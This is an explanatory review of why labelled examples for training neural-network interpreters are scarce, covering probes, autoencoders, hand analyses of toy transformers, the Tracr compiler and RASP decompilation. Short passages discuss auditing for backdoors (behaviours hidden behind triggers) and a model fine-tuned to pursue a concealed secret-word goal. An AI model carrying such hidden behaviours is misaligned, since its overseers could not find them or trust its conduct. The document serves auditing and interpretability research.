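# The shortage of labelled data for training AI interpreters of neural networks

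## What would an interpreter have to be trained on?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network computes and how. They still do much of this work by hand, which is slow, and modern networks are very large. One proposed remedy is to train a second network, an interpreter, that takes the network under study (the subject model) as input and outputs a statement about it. Training an interpreter in the usual way requires many subject models with known correct explanations, and hardly any such models exist. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) could identify only a few such pairs of network and description.

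### Weights, activations and the tools for reading them

A neural network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a fixed weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, write this as z = w·x + b, followed by a = f(z). A very common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The result, a, is the unit's activation. The weights (a term that usually includes the biases) stay the same for every input, while the activations are recomputed for each one. A training algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones.

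Current language models are transformers, which combine layers of the kind just described with attention layers. In an attention layer, the activations at one position in a text depend on those at other positions. Large transformers have billions of weights. Anyone with a copy of the model can inspect every weight and activation, but doing so does not by itself explain how the model works.

Researchers can use probes and sparse autoencoders to get readable information out of activations. A probe is a small classifier that they train to predict one property from the activations, such as whether the text is in French. A sparse autoencoder splits each set of activations into a combination of many features, with a penalty during training when too many are active at once. Researchers split activations this way because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets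 out, they hypothesise that a language model packs more features into its activations than there are dimensions, so that each neuron takes part in many features. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) point out in *Weight Oracles* that neither tool produces an interpretation in natural language. A probe predicts only the property its maker chose, and people still have to name the long list of features that a sparse autoencoder produces.

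### The training problem

The weights of a network, once its architecture is known, fix what it does on every possible input, and neural networks can in principle approximate any function. So why not simply learn a function from weights to interpretations? Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, puts the question in about those words. The standard way to learn a function is supervised learning, which means fitting a model to examples that come with their correct answers. For an interpreter, each example is a pair (M, y). M is a subject model, or a record of its activations, and y is the label, the correct explanation. A loss function L measures how far the interpreter's output I(M) lies from y. Given n pairs, training looks for the interpreter that makes the average loss as small as it can:

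minimise over I:  (1/n) · [ L(I(M₁), y₁) + L(I(M₂), y₂) + … + L(I(Mₙ), yₙ) ]

An interpreter has to be trained on a large number of subject models. In one of Atkinson's experiments, the subject models were tiny networks of 5,000 weights. Some had learned to accept any run of the letter "a", and the others only runs of even length. The interpreter only had to tell the two kinds apart, but it needed more than 100,000 subject models to do this well. It needed so many partly because swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, changes the order of the weights but not what the network computes, and an interpreter has to learn that such rearrangements make no difference.

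The formula also rewards correct answers only on the pairs in the collection. If the subject models that people care about differ from those in the collection, a low average loss does not guarantee correct answers about them. This difference between training examples and later use is called a distribution shift.

Nobody can compute the loss without y, so something else has to replace y. Suppose that people, or another model, score each explanation by how convincing it is. A false explanation that reads well then scores as highly as a true one, and training pushes the interpreter towards plausibility. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) gives an example of a plausible wrong answer. Ahmed gave Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of several small image classifiers as text. One of them sorted satellite images into six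 kinds of land cover with 99.57% accuracy. Claude described it as a classifier of animal photographs from CIFAR-10, a familiar public dataset, and named "frog" as the output favoured by a feature that actually responds most to trees. These were mostly single runs, and Ahmed did not train the model for the task. Still, a rater who did not know where the network came from would have had little reason to mark the answer down.

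A cleverer replacement for y is the activation itself. In a natural language autoencoder, one language model (the verbaliser) writes a text about an activation h, and another (the reconstructor) is trained to rebuild h from that text alone. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives the training objective as the expected distance between h and its reconstruction. Unlike a plausibility score, this ties the text to the subject model, but no term in the objective compares a true account with a false one. Denamganaï tested one released pair of models, using the reconstructor to score accounts. The verbaliser's account scored better than an account of a different activation in all 320 comparisons. It scored better than an account that differed only in a single false claim just 60.2% of the time over 35 cases, about one and a half standard errors above guessing.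 The result comes from a single author's draft, and he had to assume that the verbaliser's own account was true.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that explanations learned without labels make verifiably false claims about the input text, at a rate that does not fall with training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training makes the explanations more useful for predicting the subject model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. A modified objective limited the increase in such details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that results on every test improved early in training, but that extended training could worsen results on some of their auditing tests. Label-free training therefore produces something useful, but it is a poor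 substitute for labels when the truth of a particular claim matters.

### Two networks, one behaviour

The label y could describe the subject model's behaviour or its mechanism. A behaviour label describes what the model does, such as "misclassifies images that carry a certain patch". A mechanism label describes, step by step, how the model computes its output and which parts carry out each step. The two kinds of label differ even for networks with two hidden units (units between input and output).

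Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each of them 0 or 1, and the task of outputting 1 when exactly one input is 1. Logicians call this function XOR. One network for it, which may be called the sum network, computes

ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

These are the weights that Jurafsky and Martin print in their textbook. (Their version passes the output through one more ReLU, which changes nothing on these inputs.) A different solution, the difference network, computes

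ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

| x1 | x2 | Sum network: ReLU(x1+x2) | Sum network: ReLU(x1+x2−1) | Sum network: output | Difference network: ReLU(x1−x2) | Difference network: ReLU(x2−x1) | Difference network: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two output columns agree in every row, so the behaviour label "outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1" is correct for both networks, and anyone can write it after running either network on the four inputs. The mechanism labels differ and can't be determined from the outputs. The sum network counts the ones and subtracts 2 if the count reaches two. The difference network has one unit for "x1 without x2" and another for "x2 without x1", and adds them.

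Recording the activations helps somewhat, because the hidden columns differ. A probe for which of the two inputs is 1 would work on the difference network but fail on the sum network, where the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) give identical activations. Someone still has to turn this clue about the mechanism into an account of the steps, which a person can do at a glance when there are two units.

More test inputs don't always settle the matter either. They do separate these two networks, because the input (½, ½) gives 1 in the sum network and 0 in the difference network. But the formula 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1 + x2 matches the difference network on every pair of real numbers, even though it uses a single ReLU and different steps, so no test input could distinguish the two.

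Thurnherr and Riesen generated random programs in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and examined 10,000 of them. About 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, but only about 5% had the same code as another program. The gap probably overstates the variety of mechanisms, because they acknowledge that programs with different code may turn into the same transformer weights.

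Mechanisms are also hard to label because a network may not have exactly one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide a mechanistic explanation into a "what" (the algorithm) and a "where" (the parts of the network that carry it out). They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, including one that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units. In it they found 85 different sub-networks that each reproduced XOR perfectly on their own, and on average 535.8 consistent ways of reading the units of each sub-network as logic gates. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found perfect matches for both, in 159 placements altogether. They also trained networks with different layer widths, and none had exactly one explanation of the first kind, a sub-network with its units read as logic gates. Training a network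 on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, so the problem may be milder in networks that perform more tasks, but the searches covered only toy networks.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same network equally well, since an explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it might be good enough. It does matter for training an interpreter, because the loss L(I(M), y) treats the label y as the right answer and penalises any other explanation, including one that fits the network equally well. Whoever assembles mechanism labels has to decide which explanation counts as correct or design a loss that accepts equivalent ones.

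### What the labels are good for

Behaviour labels suit an auditor who wants to know whether a model does something it should not, and who does not need to know how the model stores the relevant information. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model fine-tuned to make its user guess the secret word "tree" without ever using the word. An activation oracle, a second language model that answers plain-language questions about the first one's activations, revealed both the aim of the game and the word.

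Researchers can easily get behaviour labels by running a model, but only for inputs that someone thinks to try. Ordinary testing misses backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Kabra and colleagues argue that activation-based methods miss them too, because an auditor who does not know the trigger cannot record the activations it would cause. This is the main reason to use interpreters that read weights instead. Hidden triggers also make labels hardest to get for the behaviours an auditor most wants to find, unless the researcher planted them. Atkinson planted harmless behaviours by training 60,000 image classifiers, each to recognise one object class that he had assigned from a set of a thousand, so he knew every label.

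A mechanism label supports predictions about inputs that nobody has tested. On the input (2, 0), the sum network outputs 0 and the difference network outputs 2. These outputs follow from the steps each network computes, but not from the description "outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1". *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) discusses a conjecture of this kind for transformers, that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. The paper adds that the existence of such a program does not show that a trained model computes its answers in any such readable way. Predictions from a label are reliable only if the label is faithful, meaning that it describes what the subject model in fact computes.

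### Where labels could come from

Atkinson notes that people who knew the truth about the property they care about would not need an interpreter. In practice, researchers therefore take labels from cases where the answer is easy to get and hope that the interpreter will carry over to cases where it is not. Analysing ordinary trained networks by hand would avoid much of that gap, but it takes far too much labour per network to supply thousands of labels. Researchers can instead start from a program and compute a transformer's weights from it, as the compiler *Tracr* does, so that the program serves as the label. They can also train networks to have a chosen behaviour or defect; Kabra and colleagues trained their interpreter on networks with deliberate harmless flaws and then tested it on backdoors. Another option is to copy labels from probes and other existing tools, along with their errors.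 Researchers can also ask about the text that the subject model was reading, which itself supplies the answer, though *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an interpreter can score well on such questions by reconstructing the text and answering from that. Finally, they can skip special training and give the weights to a general language model, which already works to some extent with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to a report by Takehi and colleagues that Ahmed summarises.

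## Why are there so few fully interpreted models?

The most direct way to get mechanism labels would be to work out how ordinarily trained networks operate. Software that did this automatically could label thousands of networks, but researchers want the labels so that they can build that software. Until it exists, people have to explain each network by hand.

### A network explained by hand

The best-known hand analysis concerns a small transformer that does modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to take two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network has a single layer, with four attention heads (units that move information between positions) followed by 512 hidden units. It soon memorised its training data, which was 30% of the 12,769 possible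 pairs, but it began to answer the unseen pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through that data. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking, and Nanda and colleagues analysed the network to explain it.

They found that the network turns addition into rotation around a circle:

1. The embedding, a table that converts each input into activations, stores cos(w·a), sin(w·a), cos(w·b) and sin(w·b). Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
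2. The attention heads and hidden units combine these values into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(w·a)cos(w·b) − sin(w·a)sin(w·b), and into sin(w(a + b)) by the matching formula.
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(w·c) + sin(w(a + b))sin(w·c).
4. The network adds up these cosines for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 and outputs the candidate with the largest total.

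When c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high, as the example of 100 + 20 shows. The table weights all five frequencies equally, but the trained network does so only roughly.

| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
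| 15 (wrong) | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that this account is faithful. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's outputs raised its loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas that each use one frequency, which raised the loss by only 3%.

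However, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that this account describes what enters and leaves the hidden units in step 2, but not how the units compute one from the other. A single ReLU unit cannot multiply two cosines, and the account does not explain how 512 of them do it together. Yip and colleagues explained this for a variant of the network with fixed attention. Each unit in that variant contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the sum of the rectangles approximates an integral that equals the required cosine. They confirmed this on another 150 transformers, nearly two years after the original analysis.

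The original analysis took weeks and, according to Nanda and colleagues, "significant amounts of manual effort". In a review of his first write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda called the model unusually easy to interpret because it was small and its task was clean, but he added that some of its details remained unexplained.

One decompiler (an interpreter that outputs the program a network implements) needed about 550,000 training examples. At a hypothetical rate of one network per researcher per week, one researcher would take about 10,600 years to label that many, and a thousand researchers would take more than ten years. That rate is optimistic for networks much larger than the modular addition network.

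Finding the first label also doesn't make the next one quick to find. Small transformers learn modular multiplication too, but their algorithm remained poorly characterised until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), more than three years later. Earlier work had pointed to solutions that use all frequencies, which looked much messier than the handful used for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* shows that this apparent complexity comes from the choice of coordinates. Every non-zero remainder can be written as a power of a suitable base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. With remainders after division by 7 and base 3, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which leaves remainder 5 (as does 2 × 6 = 12). Expressed in exponents, the network's activations again use few frequencies, and its algorithm is again addition. The explanation is simple, but finding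 it took a new idea and not just more time.

### What a circuit analysis leaves out

Researchers have published many analyses of models larger than these, but most describe a circuit, the part of a network that produces one particular behaviour. One much-studied circuit completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Even a perfect account of that circuit would leave nearly everything else the language model does unexplained, so it could serve as a label for that behaviour but hardly for the whole model.

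Even within its one task, a circuit may cover only some inputs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* notes that researchers usually find circuits for a particular sentence template and input length. A circuit that shows which positions the model uses to copy ten symbols does not give a rule for copying twenty. A program would give one rule for all lengths, which is closer to what a mechanism label should contain.

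Circuit analyses can also miss part of the behaviour they set out to explain. This is true even of induction heads, which are among the best-understood parts of language models. In the textbook account, one attention head marks each word with the word before it. A later head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it there. After "James", it would predict "Bond" if "James Bond" had appeared before. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda described tests of this account by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on a two-layer model. When the researchers restricted the head to this rule, it did not perform especially well. It did significantly better when they let it match several recent words instead of one. Nanda had not verified these results, but he concluded that the textbook account was correct and important, though not necessarily complete.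 An interpreter trained with that account as its label would learn to leave out any behaviour the account misses.

### Several correct labels for one network

Whoever writes a mechanism label also has to choose a level of detail, and modular addition shows how much depends on the choice. Networks very similar to Nanda's sometimes learn a different procedure, which Zhong and colleagues named the "pizza" algorithm to distinguish it from Nanda's "clock". A pizza network averages the points for a and b on the circle and then doubles the angle of the result. As Yip and colleagues set out, candidate c then receives

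|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

from each frequency, where the clock gives only the second factor. If a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average lies close to the centre and that frequency contributes almost nothing. (The pizza networks that Yip and colleagues studied make up for this with extra frequencies, each twice one of the main ones.) Zhong and colleagues even found both algorithms side by side in a single network.

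Researchers dispute whether clock and pizza are different mechanisms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any whole number from 0 to 90. If those remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. The prime 113 has no such factors, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a set of approximate matches, and the network picks the candidate that fits every frequency. In the table above, frequency 14 barely separates 7 from 15, and frequency 35 rules 15 out. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. They compare clock and pizza to two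 implementations of one search algorithm that compile to quite different machine code.

Both descriptions can be true of the same network. If the label is "clock", the abstract answer counts as wrong or at best incomplete. If the label is the abstract algorithm, an interpreter can get full marks without being able to distinguish the "clock" algorithm from the "pizza" algorithm.

Some disagreements are about facts rather than detail. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended Nanda's approach from modular addition to other mathematical groups, including permutations, and proposed one algorithm for all of them. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues later reverse-engineered permutation networks trained under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. A training set of hand-made labels would probably contain some factual mistakes like this.

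Even if researchers settled the level of detail and corrected the mistakes, a network could still have more than one label, as Méloux and colleagues showed with XOR networks. An evaluator therefore needs a way to decide when two explanations count as the same.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they estimate equivalence from samples. To compare models A and B, they make variants of A by altering parts that play no role in the behaviour, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then measure whether A's activations are closer to its variant's than to B's, and repeat the comparison from B's side. If the two models share an algorithm, the variant should be closer about half the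 time. Their score, called congruity, is 1 when the variant is closer half the time and 0 when it is always closer.

They tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that rely on counting, and built 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy could hardly distinguish them. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, and sorting algorithms scored 0.01 with counting algorithms. Congruity can therefore also show when explanations are nearly the same, which a right-or-wrong score can't do.

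On the John-and-Mary task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families, although Sun and Toneva could not explain why a few cross-family pairs scored higher. Their test does not yet remove the need for analysis by hand, because they relied on those earlier studies to know which parts of each model they could safely alter.

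An interpreter's score should therefore not depend on an exact match with the label. But accepting every program with the right outputs would be too lenient, because any of Sun and Toneva's six algorithms would then be accepted as a description of any other. One compromise, which Sun and Toneva did not try, might be to build a network from the interpreter's answer and measure its congruity with the subject model. For now, a bad score against a single label could mean either that the interpreter is wrong or that it has found another valid explanation.

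### Networks trained to be readable

One way to reduce the labour is to train networks that are simpler inside. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes transformers that OpenAI trained on Python code with nearly all weights set to zero. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and zeroed the rest, leaving about 1 weight in 1,000 non-zero in the sparsest models. Each unit then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept across many units.

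Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other unit frozen at its average activation. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code about equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

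They then chose three circuits that seemed simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about one researcher-day per circuit. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string.

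Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. From this description, Gao and colleagues predicted two mistakes. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close two brackets on a flat list. A very long nested list should dilute the average, so that the model closes only one. The model made both mistakes, which is strong evidence for the description because neither would have been obvious from the model's behaviour on ordinary lists.

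At one researcher-day per circuit, interpreting 550,000 circuits to get labels would still take one researcher about 2,100 years, working five days a week. Each circuit would also cover only one task, not the whole network. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other two circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted are more entangled.

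Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have not scaled them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them readable, and do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. An interpreter trained on labelled sparse models would therefore face a large distribution shift when used on an ordinary language model.

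Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with bridges that translate activations between them at each layer. In one test, they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar edit in another task had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary, and two successful edits don't amount to anything close to a label for the ordinary model.

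### Extracting programs without a trained interpreter

The other approach starts with normally trained transformers and uses no labels. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a procedure that rewrites a transformer as a program and then shortens the program. The procedure avoids the circularity for the networks on which it works, because it doesn't have to be trained on explained examples.

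The rewriting step follows every path that information can take through the network and gives each one its own variable. These variables refer to symbols and positions in the input, not to hidden units, which makes the program potentially readable. The program matches the transformer exactly as long as a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations inside the network. But the program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers. For finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer transformer became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer transformer became one of 16,201,616 lines.

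The shortening step deletes whatever has little effect on the output. Where possible, it also replaces the remaining matrices with named operations from a library, such as "select the positions whose symbol equals the current one". Both programs for finding the most frequent character shrank to equivalent three-line versions, which count the symbols and output the most common one. The researchers counted an extraction as successful if, on at least 90% of test inputs, the program's predictions matched the transformer's at every position that mattered.

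They applied the procedure to small transformers with up to four layers. They trained these on inputs shorter than 50 symbols and then tested whether they could handle inputs of up to 150. Success depended heavily on the answer:

| Type of task | Handled longer inputs? | Tasks | Successful extractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms (copying, sorting, counting and others) | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithms | no | 3 | 0 |
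| Formal languages (such as well-nested brackets) | yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | no | 3 | 0 |

The extracted programs often matched what theorists had guessed. The program for copying a string without repeated symbols is the induction-head rule, which the procedure found without human help. The sorting program repeatedly picks the smallest number larger than the current one. But one of its operations matched nothing in the library, so the researchers had to work out its meaning from examples of its inputs and outputs. Training on the same task from different random starting weights can also produce somewhat different programs, although in practice they were often similar.

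The procedure might be able to mass-produce labels, because it needs much less human work than reading a circuit and researchers could train many small transformers on each task. But a program that passes the 90% test may still disagree with its network on one input in ten. The researchers also selected favourable models, keeping the one that handled longer inputs best for each task. The procedure still failed on five formal languages, so handling longer inputs well is not enough for it to work. In at least one of these failures, a model for brackets nested up to three deep, the linear replacement for layer normalisation did not work.

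The paper argues that failure on the other models is informative, not a flaw, since a network that breaks down on longer inputs probably relies on shortcuts and contains no short program to find. That may well be right, but it leaves those networks without labels. The paper also considers a whole language model unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, though parts of one might. Labels collected this way would come only from networks that had learned a short program, so an interpreter's training data would include no examples of the networks that people have no other tool for interpreting.

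## How can a network be built around a known program?

Hand analysis starts from a finished network and looks for its program. Researchers can instead write the program first and then make a network that carries it out, so the label exists before the network does. They can have a compiler calculate the weights from the program, or they can train a transformer with a penalty for internal steps that depart from the program. Compiled networks have exact labels, but their weights look very little like those of ordinary trained networks. Training with the penalty produces much more ordinary networks but leaves some doubt about their labels.

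### A programming language for transformers

Either way, the program may only use steps that a transformer can perform. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) with this in mind, in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP program starts from two sequences: the tokens of the input, which are single letters in the example below, and their positions, or indices, which count from 0. It builds further sequences of the same length using three main operations:

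- **Elementwise** operations compute each entry from the entries at the same position, for example by adding 1 to every index.
- **Select** compares all pairs of positions and produces a grid of yes-or-no answers. Position i selects position j if a chosen condition holds for that pair.
- **Aggregate** takes such a grid and a sequence of numbers, and gives each position the average of the numbers at the positions it selected.

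Elementwise operations correspond to a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. A select followed by an aggregate corresponds to an attention head and is the only way a RASP program can move information between positions.

A program of three lines can compute, at every position, the fraction of letters so far that equal "x":

```
is_x     = (tokens == "x")
so_far   = select(indices, indices, <=)
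fraction = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line makes each position select itself and everything before it, and the third averages is_x over the selected positions.

| Position | Letter | Selected letters | Average of is_x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | x | 1/1 = 1 |
| 1 | a | x, a | (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 |
| 2 | c | x, a, c | (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3 |
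| 3 | x | x, a, c, x | (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2 |

### From program to weights

*Tracr*, a compiler from Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, turns RASP programs into transformer weights without any training. It works in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. It lists the values that each node could take. The list is finite because the user fixes the alphabet and the maximum input length. With at most four letters, for instance, the fraction of "x" can only be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1.
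3. It translates each node separately, turning elementwise operations into feed-forward layers and select-aggregate pairs into attention heads.
4. It assigns these pieces to layers, so that each value is ready before another piece needs it.
5. It reserves separate activations for every variable in the program.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

A real attention head gives each position j a score sⱼ and then a weight of exp(sⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all positions, so the weights add up to 1. To imitate yes-or-no selection, the compiler makes the scores extreme, by default 100 for selected positions and 0 for the rest. At the last position of "x a c x", all four letters score 100, and each gets a weight of almost exactly 1/4. The head outputs ¼·1 + ¼·0 + ¼·0 + ¼·1 = ½, as the program requires. The compiler also places a start marker before the input and gives it a score of 50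 in this head. A position that selects no letters therefore attends to the marker, whose weight is otherwise negligible.

The compiled network for the example has four layers:

| Component | What it computes | Result for x, a, c, x |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer 1 | nothing | – |
| Feed-forward layer 1 | is_x | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Attention layer 2 | so_far and fraction | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Feed-forward layer 2 | nothing | – |

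The idle layers exist because the architecture alternates between attention and feed-forward layers, starting with attention, but this program needs a feed-forward layer first. The compiler records which component carries out each line of the program, so the label includes both what the network computes and where it does so.

The compiler doesn't accept everything that RASP allows. For example, it cannot join two selections with "or", because a single attention head has no straightforward way to do this. Lindner and colleagues still compiled programs for all the tasks in *Thinking Like Transformers*, after rewriting a few of the programs.

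### What compiled weights lack

The example network has 14 activations at each position. Twelve hold the input (the letters, the positions and a constant), one holds is_x and one holds the fraction. A reader who knows this can follow the computation by looking at the activations. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) lists what makes compiled networks like this one unrealistic. Most of their weights and activations are exactly zero, whereas training leaves small non-zero values almost everywhere. They also use only a small part of their activations for the task, and no two features share neurons. An interpreter trained on compiled networks could learn to look for the few non-zero weights, which would be useless on a trained network.

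Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing them. They added one matrix, W, that maps the 14 activations to a smaller set. Every layer reads from this set through W and writes back through it. They froze all other weights and trained W alone, with a loss that penalised wrong final outputs and any difference from the original network's output at each layer.

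For the example program, the compressed network needed only six activations per position to do the task about as well as the original. With eight, each of the three features that matter (the input letter "x", is_x and the fraction) mostly kept its own activation. The compression discarded the letters "a", "b" and "c", which the program never needs to tell apart, and packed the positions into overlapping combinations of activations. Researchers call this overlap superposition.

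Compression was less faithful to a network compiled from a sorting program. To sort 3, 1, 2, the program works out where each number belongs (positions 2, 0 and 1) and moves it there. The compiled network stores each target position as a row of zeros with a single 1, so position 2 is (0, 0, 1). After compression, the network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. It apparently stored the target position as a single number instead. A label that describes how the network stores each value would therefore be wrong, though one that lists only the steps might still be correct. Lindner and colleagues accept that the compiler's annotations are then no longer an exact ground truth, even though they had trained the compressed network to match the original layer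 by layer.

They advise treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique". Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), whose collection *TracrBench* is meant for such tests, argue that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones. If they are right, failing on compiled networks would rule a method out. But Lindner and colleagues point out that some methods might rely on properties only real networks have, so a method could fail on compiled networks and still be useful.

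### Training a network to follow a program

Compression leaves the compiled structure in place. Gupta and colleagues object that this includes any components that are entirely zero. The alternative is to train a new network, but training it only on the program's inputs and outputs would not be enough, because many mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns of ordinarily trained transformers with those of their RASP programs. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) reports that they found varying degrees of similarity. For reversing a string, the patterns matched only partly.

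Weiss and colleagues also trained a transformer on the program's attention patterns as well as its outputs. The task was to count, for each letter, how many different letters occur as often as it does. The transformer reached 99.9% accuracy, with attention patterns close to the intended ones. However, an attention pattern only determines which positions a head reads from, not what information the head takes from them.

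Interchange intervention training constrains the values themselves. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. Researchers first assign each variable in the program to a part of the network. For the fraction program, they might assign is_x to a particular feed-forward layer. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Pick two inputs, a base such as "x a c x" and a source such as "a x x a".
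2. Run the program on the source and record is_x, which is 0, 1, 1, 0. Run the program on the base, but with this recorded value in place of its own. The program now outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2.
3. Do the same with the network. Record the activations of the assigned layer on the source and insert them while the network processes the base.
4. Adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2.

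If the assigned layer carried something other than is_x, or if later layers got their information about "x" from elsewhere, the swap would generally produce the wrong output. The network can satisfy the requirement on all pairs only if the layer plays the same role as is_x in the program.

A network can give correct outputs on every input and still fail this test. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate it with a tiny network for "and", which should answer "true" when both inputs are 1. It has two hidden units and answers "true" if their sum minus 1 is positive:

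h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2  
h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.50·x2

The network answers all four ordinary inputs correctly. The intended program has one variable for "x1 is 1", assigned to h1, and another for "x2 is 1", assigned to h2. When the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 0), replacing the base's h1 with the source's should give "true", because both variables are then true in the program. In the network, h1 = 0.45 comes from the source and h2 = 0.50 from the base, which gives 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, or "false". Its correct answers had depended on each hidden unit getting a small contribution from the other input. Over all pairs of inputs and both variables, the network agreed with the program on 81.25% of swaps. A single training update on this swap raised the figure to 100%, and the network still answered all four ordinary inputs correctly.

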